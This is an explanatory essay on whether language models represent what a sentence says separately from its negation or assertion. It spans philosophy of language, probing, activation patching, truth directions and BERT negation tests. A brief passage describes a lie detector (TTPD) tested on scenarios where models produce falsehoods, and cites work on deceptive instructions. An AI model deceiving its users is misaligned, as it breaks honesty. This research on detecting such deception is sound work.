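# Do Language Models Represent What Is Asserted Separately from Whether It Is Asserted?

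## Content, polarity and force, and how they are looked for in a model

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Much of that text consists of declarative sentences. People assert some of these, deny others, and put many forward without commitment, as a supposition, a report of someone else's opinion or a line in a story. Philosophers of language have worked since the late nineteenth century on how to separate what a sentence is about from what a speaker does with it. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models now face the related question of whether a model's internal states represent these two things separately. Anyone who wants to tell from those states whether a model treats a sentence as true needs to answer this question.

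Take the sentence "Paris is in France". Its content, which philosophers also call a proposition, is that Paris is in France. Its polarity is affirmative, and "not" would make it negative. Its force is what somebody does with the content on a given occasion. The content stays the same through all five of these uses:

| Sentence | Polarity | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | affirmative | the speaker asserts the content |
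| Paris is not in France. | negative | the speaker asserts the negation of the content |
| If Paris is in France, it is in Europe. | affirmative | the speaker supposes the content, and asserts only the whole conditional |
| Ann thinks that Paris is in France. | affirmative | the speaker attributes the content to Ann, and asserts only that she thinks so |
| "Paris is in France", spoken by an actor in a play | affirmative | the actor tells it as fiction, and asserts nothing |

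### Why Frege separated content from force

The German logician Gottlob Frege started from questions. Someone who asks whether Paris is in France must grasp what it would be for Paris to be in France, but doesn't assert that it is or that it isn't. Whoever answers "yes" asserts the very thing the first person asked about. In *Negation* (1919), Frege concludes that grasping a thought (his word for a content) is one act and judging it to be true is another, in plain statements as much as in questions. His other main example comes from a murder trial. A juror can accept that if the accused was in Rome when the crime took place, he is not the murderer, without knowing where the accused was or who did it. Frege counts one act of judgment here and three thoughts, namely the conditional, its if-clause and its main clause. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held much the same view. In a passage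 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, he says that a proposition stays the same whether people affirm, deny, doubt or ask about it.

The British philosopher Peter Geach called this "the Frege point". In *Assertion* (1965), he argued that "p" must have the same sense both times it appears in modus ponens, the inference "if p then q; p; so q". An example is "If Paris is in France, it is in Europe; Paris is in France; so it is in Europe." The speaker asserts "Paris is in France" only the second time. If the words changed their meaning along with their force, the argument would be invalid because it would use the same words in two senses. The argument is plainly valid, so the meaning must stay the same while the force changes.

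Geach used this point against several theories of his day. J. L. Austin had held that a person who says "I know Smith's Vermeer is a forgery" gives hearers a guarantee and describes nothing. But the same words fit into an if-clause ("If I know Smith's Vermeer is a forgery without being an expert, it must be clumsy work"), where nobody guarantees anything. If the speaker then adds that they know it is a forgery and that they are not an expert, it follows that it must be clumsy work. Austin's account cannot explain how a guarantee could serve as a premise in this argument.

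Geach also noticed that no word in ordinary language marks a sentence as asserted. Even "It is true that" can appear in an if-clause, where it asserts nothing. Readers of non-fiction instead presume that a sentence is asserted when it stands on its own. Some clauses commit the speaker even inside a longer sentence. Someone who says "Ann has pointed out that Paris is in France" is committed to Paris being in France, and someone who says "Ann is under the illusion that Paris is in France" is committed to the opposite. Both commitments remain if "if" is put in front. "Ann thinks that Paris is in France" carries no commitment either way. Force is therefore harder than polarity to detect from text alone, because "not" is a visible word, while assertion shows mostly in the absence of surrounding words that would cancel it.

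### Negation and denial

According to Frege, a speaker who says "Paris is not in France" asserts a thought that contains "not", rather than doing the opposite of asserting that Paris is in France. In "If Paris is not in France, my map is wrong", the negated clause is unasserted and the speaker denies nothing. Logic therefore needs a "not" that belongs to the thought, and Frege argued that this makes a special act of denial superfluous. A logician who treats denial as a second way of judging still needs "not" for unasserted clauses, and so uses three elements where assertion and "not" would be enough.

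A second argument concerns inference. *Weak Rejection* (Incurvati and Schlöder, 2017) reconstructs it with an example. The first premise is "If the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder." The second is the answer "No" to the question "Was he in Berlin?" The conclusion is that he did not commit the murder. If "No" asserts that he was not in Berlin, the inference is ordinary modus ponens, since the second premise repeats the if-clause of the first. If "No" is instead a special act directed at "he was in Berlin", the second premise no longer matches the if-clause. Frege took this as a reason to read "No" as an assertion that the accused was not in Berlin.

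Timothy Smiley revived the rival view, now called bilateralism, in 1996. He replied that the inference can be valid without being modus ponens. Someone who asserts "if p then q" and rejects q ought to reject p, and this rule seems valid with rejection treated as a separate act. *Rejection and valuations* (Incurvati and Smith, 2009) sets out Smiley's system in Ian Rumfitt's notation, where +P asserts P, −P rejects P, and +¬P asserts the negation of P. +P and −P express different attitudes to the same content, while +P and +¬P express the same attitude to different contents.

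The best evidence for the bilateralists comes from cases where "no" commits the speaker to less than a negation would. Asked whether X or Y will win an election, someone may answer "No, X or Y or Z will win" without claiming that X and Y will both lose. Incurvati and Schlöder give another example, "No, not as far as I know", said about tomorrow's seminar, and show that such weak rejections can still serve as premises. But if denial is an act, it is unclear what it would be to suppose a denial for the sake of argument. Nils Kürbis has argued that the idea is unintelligible; *Supposition* (2025) answers him by treating bilateral logic as a statement of the norms of discourse.

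On either view, a "not" inside an if-clause must modify the content. Incurvati and Smith suggest that some free-standing uses of "not" may instead express rejection, as "No!" does, so the written form alone does not always show whether a speaker is negating the content or rejecting it.

### The objection that no content is free of force

Peter Hanks rejects the separation. In the Collège de France's *Varieties of cancellation*, he argues that anything true or false must involve a position on how things are, so a content that is neutral and yet true or false makes no sense. For Hanks, a proposition is a type of act, predicating a property of an object. A tour guide and an actor who both say "Paris is in France" perform the same act, but the stage cancels its usual consequences. Hanks (2019), in *On cancellation*, extends this to the parts of an "or" sentence, where the speaker predicates without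 asserting. Soames (2015), in *Reply to Peter Hanks and Ray Buchanan*, answers that people represent things neutrally all the time. Someone who imagines a ball as red represents it as red, but makes no mistake if the ball is green. Stokke (2016), in a review of Hanks's *Propositional Content*, objects that if the guide and the actor do the same thing and only the setting differs, one could equally say that the guide's setting adds assertion to a neutral content. Hanks can fairly reply that Frege needs cancellation too, because Frege tied assertion to the declarative form of sentences, which if-clauses share.

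Schmitz and Mras, in their *Introduction* to a collection on this dispute, call the Frege–Soames position a "plus account", on which force is added to a neutral content, and Hanks's a "minus account", on which some contexts remove force. The labels apply fairly well to language models, since a model could mark the sentences that a writer asserts, or it could treat assertion as the default and mark only the exceptions. On both accounts, something must differ between the guide's sentence and the actor's, and an experimenter can look for that difference without first deciding which account of propositions is right.

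### Two separate questions

Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" changes what the speaker asserts and makes a true sentence false. Putting "if" in front removes only the speaker's commitment to the clause, which keeps its content and is still true. Negation and supposition can also be combined, since people suppose negated contents as easily as they assert them.

A reader who overlooked every "not" would take "Paris is not in France" for the claim that it is. A reader who overlooked every "if" would come away believing every hypothesis in the book. These are different mistakes, and a language model might make one without the other. They call for different experiments as well. An instrument that detects whether a sentence is true ought to reverse its verdict when "not" goes in and keep it when "if" does. That second result would show nothing about whether the model registers the supposition,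 so the experimenter has to look for force separately. (Whether a chatbot asserts anything with its own output is a further matter.)

### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text.

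Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position by itself. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there, so that leaving aside some rescaling, the first block of a transformer computes

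x₁ = x₀ + a(x₀)
x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

where x₀ stands for the starting vectors, a for the attention layer and m for the MLP. Later blocks continue in the same way, and a last step converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made this way of describing a transformer standard among people who try to reverse-engineer them. *The Residual Stream*, an online introduction, compares it to a shared workspace that every component reads from and writes to.

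In models of this kind, information flows only from left to right, so the vector at "Paris" in "Paris is not in France" cannot reflect the "not" that follows. The model has to combine content and polarity at a later position, often the last token of the sentence, and researchers usually look there. Similarly, an "if" at the start of a sentence can affect the vectors at all later positions, but the "Ann thinks" in "Paris is in France, Ann thinks" cannot affect the vectors for the words before it.

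### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from a model's internal vectors. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a few hundred true and false statements through the model, saves the vector at one layer and position for each, and fits a formula to part of the collection. For a linear probe the formula is a weighted sum,

score = w · h + b

where h is the saved vector, w a list of weights and b a constant. The weights w pick out a direction in the space of vectors. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers speak of a truth direction. The researcher then tries the probe on statements that it did not learn from.

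The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true from false statements but ranks them in reverse. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a probe counts as generalising to a new topic if its AUROC exceeds 0.5, which includes both a probe at 0.55 and one at 0.99.

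A powerful probe may learn to compute a property from other information in the vectors, even if the model never computes it. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on an artificial task with arbitrary labels. If the probe does just as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence that the model represents the property. Linear probes are less likely to learn the property themselves, but they can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and researchers disagree about which kind of probe to prefer. Any probe can detect only the properties that researchers choose to test for, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes as inherent in the method.

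### Activation patching

Unlike probing, which is passive, activation patching intervenes in a model's computation. A researcher overwrites some of the model's internal vectors during one run with vectors saved from a run on a different input, then observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

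In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the change. If the output stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of sentences to find where a piece of information affects the output.

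*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to six billion parameters, found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect could lead to different interpretations. Some corruptions may also put a model in states that it never enters on normal text.

### Three tests of a separate representation

The weakest evidence that a model represents polarity separately from content is that polarity is readable, meaning that a probe can tell "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is in France". The readout should also be transferable, so that a probe fitted on some combinations of content and polarity still works on new combinations. Finally, polarity should be independently changeable, so that an intervention can alter it without altering the content, and the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The same tests apply to force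 and to content itself.

An invented model shows how little readability proves. Let its vectors have one slot for each whole sentence, with a 1 in the slot of the current sentence and 0 everywhere else. "Paris is in France" has a slot, "Paris is not in France" has another, and so on for Rome and Oslo. A linear probe for polarity can score perfectly on the sentences it learned from, by giving each negated one a positive weight and each affirmative one a negative weight. On a new sentence, "Lima is not in Peru", it has no weight to apply and can only guess. There is no such thing as polarity in this model, only a long list of sentences. Compare a model whose vectors have the form

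h = c + s·v

where c depends only on the content, v is a fixed direction that the contents do not use, and s is +1 for negated sentences and −1 for affirmative ones. A probe along v now works for every city, and changing s leaves c as it was.

Real models can fail in ways the slots do not capture. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, in some early layers, truth probes fitted on affirmative sentences were close to perfect on affirmative sentences but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards.

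Even a readout that transfers might play no part in what the model does, since a direction can be present in the residual stream without any later layer using it. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, classes decodability as correlational evidence. Patching can supply causal evidence, but replacing a whole vector replaces content, polarity and everything else at that position together, so it cannot show that any of them is separate. The researcher has to swap only the part that should carry polarity, such as the component along a probe's direction.

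The choice of sentences also matters. Suppose the model reads "Paris is indeed in France" and must answer whether that is true, and the researcher patches in the supposed polarity part from "Rome is not in Italy". If the answer changes from yes to no, the patch may have transferred the polarity or the entire Rome sentence, which is also false. "Rome is not in Spain" is a better source because it is true. If the patch transferred the whole sentence or its truth value, the answer would stay at yes. It should change to no only if the patch transferred the negation without Rome and Spain.

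A probe can sometimes read information in a model that the model does not use in its answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes on two base models (models trained to predict the next token but not yet trained further to be assistants) separated true from false negated statements about geography without error. The models' own answers were less accurate. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell true from false and negative values mean getting them the wrong way round, the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored 0.80 and the Apertus base model's scored −0.88.

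## The view that truth and polarity lie on separate axes

Some researchers think that language models represent negation in separate parts. On this view, the vector at the end of "Paris is not in France" has one direction for whether the whole sentence is true, another for whether Paris is in France, and a third for whether the sentence contains a "not". Someone who knew these directions could read each one separately. The evidence for this view came from a search for a single truth direction that would work for every kind of statement.

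### Statements about cities and their negations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) searched for such a direction in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that some of other groups' earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", so it was unclear whether those probes detected truth or something that usually goes with it.

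Marks and Tegmark wrote plain statements that the models were very likely to understand. One set follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with a true and a false statement for each city. Others give the meaning of a Spanish word or compare two numbers. They also made negated versions of the city and Spanish sets, and sets that join two city statements with "and" or "or".

Text to which a model assigns high probability is often true, and the negated statements also helped to separate these two properties. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Truth and log-probability correlated at 0.85 on the affirmative city statements and at −0.63 on the negated ones, so a probe that worked on both sets couldn't be relying only on the text's probability.

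Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where in the text to take the vectors for their probes. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, then stated that Chicago is in Canada and left the model to label this TRUE or FALSE. They replaced the model's vectors for this prompt, one at a time, with vectors from a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of vectors pushed the answer towards TRUE. These groups were at the name of the city, at the last word of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, just before the label. Marks and Tegmark used the second group, where information about the whole statement is available but the model does not yet have to produce the label.

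Their preferred probe is very simple. Its direction is a difference of means,

w = (average vector of the true statements) − (average vector of the false statements)

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. If the direction for some other property overlaps with the truth direction, the fitted direction tilts away from that property and no longer matches truth. The difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements doesn't have this problem, provided that the other property is equally common in both groups.

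The effect of negation depended on the layer. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations, so the true negations lay on the side of the false affirmatives. The two directions were roughly at right angles further into the model and lined up in later layers. The directions also depended on model size. True and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in a common direction in the largest model.

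Marks and Tegmark suggested that the models represent both truth and a second feature, which might be close association, such as that between Paris and France. This association correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. If the models represent both features, a probe fitted on affirmative and negated statements should do better than one fitted on affirmative statements alone, because the association would cancel out. It did, mostly because it did better on other negated statements.

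They then tested whether the models use these directions. They took statements about Spanish words, added the probe's direction to the vectors at the end of each false statement, and let the model label it. They scaled the direction so that it would carry the average false statement to the average true one. For true statements they subtracted it instead. A score of 0 means that the labels didn't change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real true ones, or the reverse. The difference-of-means directions scored as follows:

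| Direction taken from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, given that the directions came from sentences about cities and the test sentences were about Spanish. Logistic regression on the city statements scored only 0.13 and 0.19 in the smaller of the two models. The direction in the bottom row came from text whose last word was either likely or unlikely. The matching probe classified statements poorly, but the direction still changed the labels substantially. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, which may explain this effect. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents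 truth.

### Two truth directions in one equation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two overlapping signals into an equation. They write the vector at the end of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average vector for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, shifts all true statements in the same direction, whether affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, shifts true affirmative and true negated statements in opposite directions.

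Four averages are enough to find t_G and t_P. Among affirmative statements, p is +1, so the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, p is −1, so they differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The two differences add up to 4t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4t_P.

Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A researcher who has only affirmative statements will find the direction t_G + t_P = (1, 2) and will score each sentence by taking the dot product of its vector with this direction.

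| Sentence | τ | p | Vector | Score of the affirmative probe | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. It fails because the researcher could not tell t_G from t_P without negated statements. The vectors do contain the information needed, since a probe along t_G classifies all four sentences correctly.

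How badly the affirmative probe fails depends on how long t_P is compared with t_G. If the two are at right angles, the probe gives negated statements the score

τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

With t_P at (0, 2), true negations get a negative score, so the probe classified them as false. With t_P at (0, 1), both directions have length 1, every negated statement scores 0, and the probe does no better than chance. With t_P at (0, 0.5), the probe transfers. A true negation scores +0.75 and a false one −0.75, a narrower margin than the ±1.25 for affirmative statements. Real vectors scatter around these ideal points, so the actual AUROC rises gradually from 0 through 0.5 towards 1 as t_P shrinks.

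The relative lengths of t_G and t_P also explain what Marks and Tegmark saw. The angle between t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is more than 90° when t_P is longer than t_G, 90° when the lengths are equal, and less than 90° when t_P is shorter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found this shift from t_P to t_G across the layers of a Llama model. The layer that Bürger's team analysed is in the middle of the shift.

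Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a clear inversion in a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B), in a replication that wrote each fact in all four forms. The truth direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, where 1 means the directions coincide and −1 means they are opposite. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this cosine implies that t_P is about one and a half times as long as t_G.

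### The polarity direction

A sentence's position along t_P doesn't show whether the sentence is negated, although the name suggests it does and Vicidomini calls t_P the polarity direction. In the example, the affirmative sentences lie at (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and the negated ones at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). These points are the corners of a rectangle, with the affirmative sentences on one diagonal and the negated ones on the other. No straight line separates the affirmative sentences from the negated ones, so a linear probe confined to this plane cannot read polarity.

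Bürger's team found a separate direction for polarity by training another classifier to tell negated statements from affirmative ones. Their lie detector, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), measures how far a vector lies along t_G and the polarity direction, then uses those two numbers to classify the statement as true or false. The training statements cover six topics, each in affirmative and negated form: cities, Spanish words, inventors, chemical symbols, classes of animals and assorted facts.

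The two truth directions appeared in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B, which come from two companies and differ in size. Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and that it reached 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points, on 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself produces the falsehoods. Those scenarios look little like "The city of Paris is not in Spain", so the result is good evidence that t_G isn't an artifact of the templates.

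*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found the same kind of advantage on new sentence forms. It trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on fourteen new datasets that included statements joined by "and" or "or", as well as facts from open domains. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD's signal was steady from layer 21 onwards, while the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer, even though both had been trained on negated statements.

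### Truth, negation and exclusive-or

The product τ·p is +1 for true affirmative statements and for false negated ones. It is the exclusive-or (XOR) of "true" and "negated", which holds when exactly one of the two does. A model could plausibly keep track of this product because it groups sentences by whether their content is true, regardless of negation. "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated) have the same content, which is true, so τ·p is +1 for both. "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain" also share a content, which is false, so τ·p is −1 for both.

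So t_P follows the truth of the content, whether the sentence affirms or negates it, and t_G follows the truth of the sentence as a whole. On these datasets, t_P would behave the same way if it followed only the association between terms such as Paris and France. The finding strongly supports the view that models factor the problem, because the vector seems to contain the truth value both before and after the "not" is applied.

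The truth of a sentence is the exclusive-or of "the content is true" and "the sentence is negated". Any two of these three properties determine the third, so we can't tell from the algebra which of them are basic in a model's representation. The question matters because exclusive-ors can affect probes in general.

In December 2023 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a model which represents two properties along separate directions will often represent their exclusive-or along a third, even when that combination has no obvious use. Samuel Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it, but his experiments showed that Shah was right (Marks, 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*). Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and ran them through the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.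 Linear probes could tell with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice:" and containing "not", though it is hard to see why predicting text would require this.

If two properties lie along two directions, a linear probe can also find their "and" and "or". The four combinations form a square, and a straight line can separate the corner where both properties hold ("and"), or the corner where neither does ("or"), from the other three. Exclusive-or groups opposite corners, as in the rectangle above, so a linear probe can find it only if the model's vectors extend into another dimension. Marks considered whether this might happen by chance in vectors with thousands of coordinates, but rejected that explanation after repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Marks thought it most likely that many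 other features each carry a little information about combinations of the two properties, and that a probe adds these up.

If such directions are common, t_G may be less general than it looks. For example, a model might have a direction for the exclusive-or of "true" and "in French". This direction would separate true from false English statements perfectly, so any truth probe fitted only on English would partly align with it. On French statements, the direction would point the wrong way. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements has the same problem with negation. Researchers found t_P because they varied negation, and t_G could still include a direction that depends on a property nobody has varied.

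A reader raised this worry with Bürger's team in an online discussion of their paper, using French as the example. The team agreed that they could not rule it out, since nobody can test every change in the data. But they pointed out that t_G came from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and still worked on new topics, new kinds of statement, the realistic lies and other punctuation.

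That is a reasonable answer, and Marks's results support it. A truth probe fitted on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, whereas transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much weaker. Marks also found that the vectors varied much less along the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" than along either property alone. If most exclusive-or directions are short, they will do as little damage as the t_P of length 0.5 in the example. Negation seems to be an exception, and Shah suggested a plausible reason in the discussion under the post. A model may need to combine a property with the presence of "not" by exclusive-or to compute what the "not" changes.

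### Cones of truth directions

There is also evidence that t_G is not the only direction behind a model's verdicts. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. They searched for sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Each direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" when they added it on false statements, turn "Yes" into "No" when they removed it on true ones, and leave the model's responses to ordinary instructions almost unchanged. The combinations of these directions with no negative weights form a cone.

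In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a direction in the cone flipped the answer every time, whether the cone had one dimension or five. In Gemma-2-9B, the flip rate never fell below 97.3%. In smaller models, high flip rates held for fewer dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's rate was 100% with one or two dimensions but 27.1% with five.

Bürger's equation would lead us to expect two dimensions. The statements were all affirmative, and for affirmative statements t_G and t_P both correlate with truth, so either might flip an answer. The other three dimensions need a different explanation. Because the search rewarded any direction that changed the answer, some of them may affect the choice between "Yes" and "No" rather than the model's assessment of the statement. Yu and colleagues also removed each direction at every layer simultaneously, so directions that matter at different depths could all be included in the same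 cone. Still, a researcher who has found a t_G that works can't assume that the model has no other way of reaching the same answer.

### Stronger models transfer better

If models learn to represent truth separately from polarity as they get better at language, a probe trained on affirmative statements should generalize better to negated ones in a stronger model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested this in eight Llama models, using the six topics from Bürger's team. For each topic, Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements.

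| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues found that, from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. They conclude that when probes fail on negation, the cause is mostly the model. Weaker models have no truth direction common to both polarities, so a better probe would not find one. The researchers also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights. The truth direction is therefore a product of training, rather than something a probe could produce from any large set of numbers.

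According to the equation, an affirmative probe carries over only if t_G is longer than t_P, so a model can fail this test and still have a good t_G, as Qwen2.5-1.5B does. The relative lengths of t_G and t_P also change with depth, and Bao and colleagues examined only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Some of the models that failed might have passed a few layers later. Since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, the table doesn't show how well the probes did. The trend from weaker to stronger models is hard to dismiss, but it may be a trend in how early, or by how much, t_G exceeds t_P.

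In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together also transferred to pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". They transferred on all six topics, although the results were worse for "or" than for "and" on three of them. To get such sentences right, some part of the model has to compute whether each statement is true and combine the results.

### Parts of a compound statement

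Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, found that they could decode the truth of each half of a compound sentence independently of the truth of the whole. For example, "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" and "Paris is in Spain and Rome is in Italy" are both false, so a model that represented only the truth of the whole would treat them alike. The researchers could also change the truth of the whole by intervening on one half.

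This is the closest this literature comes to showing that models build the truth of a sentence out of the truth of its parts. A model might naturally treat "not" the same way as "and", since a negated sentence also has a part, its content. But "and" is easier, because each half appears in the text as a complete affirmative statement. In "Paris is not in France", the affirmative statement never appears, so the model has to recover it from the words on either side of "not".

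### Readable, transferable, changeable

Probes can detect all three properties in the equation: whether a sentence is true, whether its content is true, and whether it contains a "not". In Marks's data, the vectors vary most along the direction for the presence of "not". Probes for the truth of a sentence also transfer to new topics and new sentence forms, as long as they were trained on both polarities or the model is strong.

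Changing one property while leaving the others in place is harder, but the 2023 interventions by Marks and Tegmark provide some evidence when interpreted with the equation. The direction computed from city statements alone is 2(t_G + t_P), and adding it to a false statement changes the readings for both the sentence and its content to true. When the direction is computed from city statements and their negations, t_P cancels out, leaving 2t_G. Adding this direction changes the reading for the sentence to true but leaves the reading for its content unchanged. The second direction did better in all four comparisons, by 23 points in one of them. The models' labels therefore seem to depend on t_G, with t_P adding nothing useful, although the equation is only an approximation and the comparison involves two models.

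A "not" also reverses the truth of a whole sentence and leaves its content alone. But Marks and Tegmark tested only affirmative sentences and did not intervene along the polarity direction. None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would reverse only the polarity component of the model's representation of "Paris is in France" and check whether the model then calls the sentence false but still answers "France" when asked where Paris is.

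Even a clean result would concern truth values more than content. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" have the same τ and the same p, so the equation gives them the same t_G and t_P components. Their difference in subject matter is encoded elsewhere in the vector. A model could therefore have a well-separated t_G and t_P and still rely more on "Paris" and "France" than on the "not" between them when predicting the next word.

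## The view that models follow the content and underweight the negation

Other researchers think that language models mainly learn which words go together, and that "not" changes their predictions only a little. "Paris" and "France" appear together in many sentences, and each one strengthens the link, whether the writer affirms that Paris is in France, denies it or asks about it. "Not" appears with almost every topic, so it gives little information about which word comes next. A model trained to predict words would therefore learn the pairings first, and the effect of "not" late or only in familiar phrases.

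A toy formula makes the prediction clearer. Suppose that after "Paris is not in", a model gives "France" the score

a − n

where a is how strongly the words about Paris support "France" and n is how much the "not" takes away, and suppose every other country scores 0. With a = 5 and n = 2, "France" still wins and the sentence comes out false. For a small French town that the model has rarely met, a might be 1. "France" then scores −1, the model names another country, and the sentence comes out true. So the model makes more mistakes with "not" about the things it knows best. A model that properly combined content with polarity would do the opposite, because knowing that Paris is in France is what allows it to rule France out.

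### Filling in negated sentences

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) built a test for such models from sentences in psychology experiments to which readers' brains had at first seemed to respond as if "not" were absent. In the simplest set, "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" can each end in "bird" or "tree". Ettinger masked the last word and counted how often BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

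A second set of only 16 sentence frames contrasts negations people might naturally say with less natural ones. A natural frame is "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very", ending in "difficult" or "easy". A less natural one is "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very", ending in "good" or "bad".

| Sentences | BERT-base, affirmative | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated |
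|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple categories | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Less natural | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

BERT scored 0% on the simple negated sentences, which means that it chose the same ending every time, with or without the "not". If "not" had made BERT's choices random, it would have scored about 50%. But BERT did use "not" in the natural sentences, where BERT-large scored 100% on the negated versions. If it had ignored the word, it would have been right on a negated sentence only where it was wrong on the affirmative one, and would have scored 25%.

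Ettinger suspects that BERT did better on the natural sentences because similar ones appear more often in its training text. BERT would then have learned how people usually continue "isn't very" without learning a general rule for "not". Its other guesses fit this explanation, since "romantic" was among the five most likely endings for both "A fast food dinner on a first date is very" and the same sentence with "isn't".

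Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They negated 42,867 fact-completion sentences with "not" or a similar word and compared five models' predictions for the missing word with and without the negation. BERT-large gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". Negation left its top prediction unchanged in 31% of the common-sense sentences. For one group of facts, a version of the older model ELMo kept the same top prediction 89% of the time.

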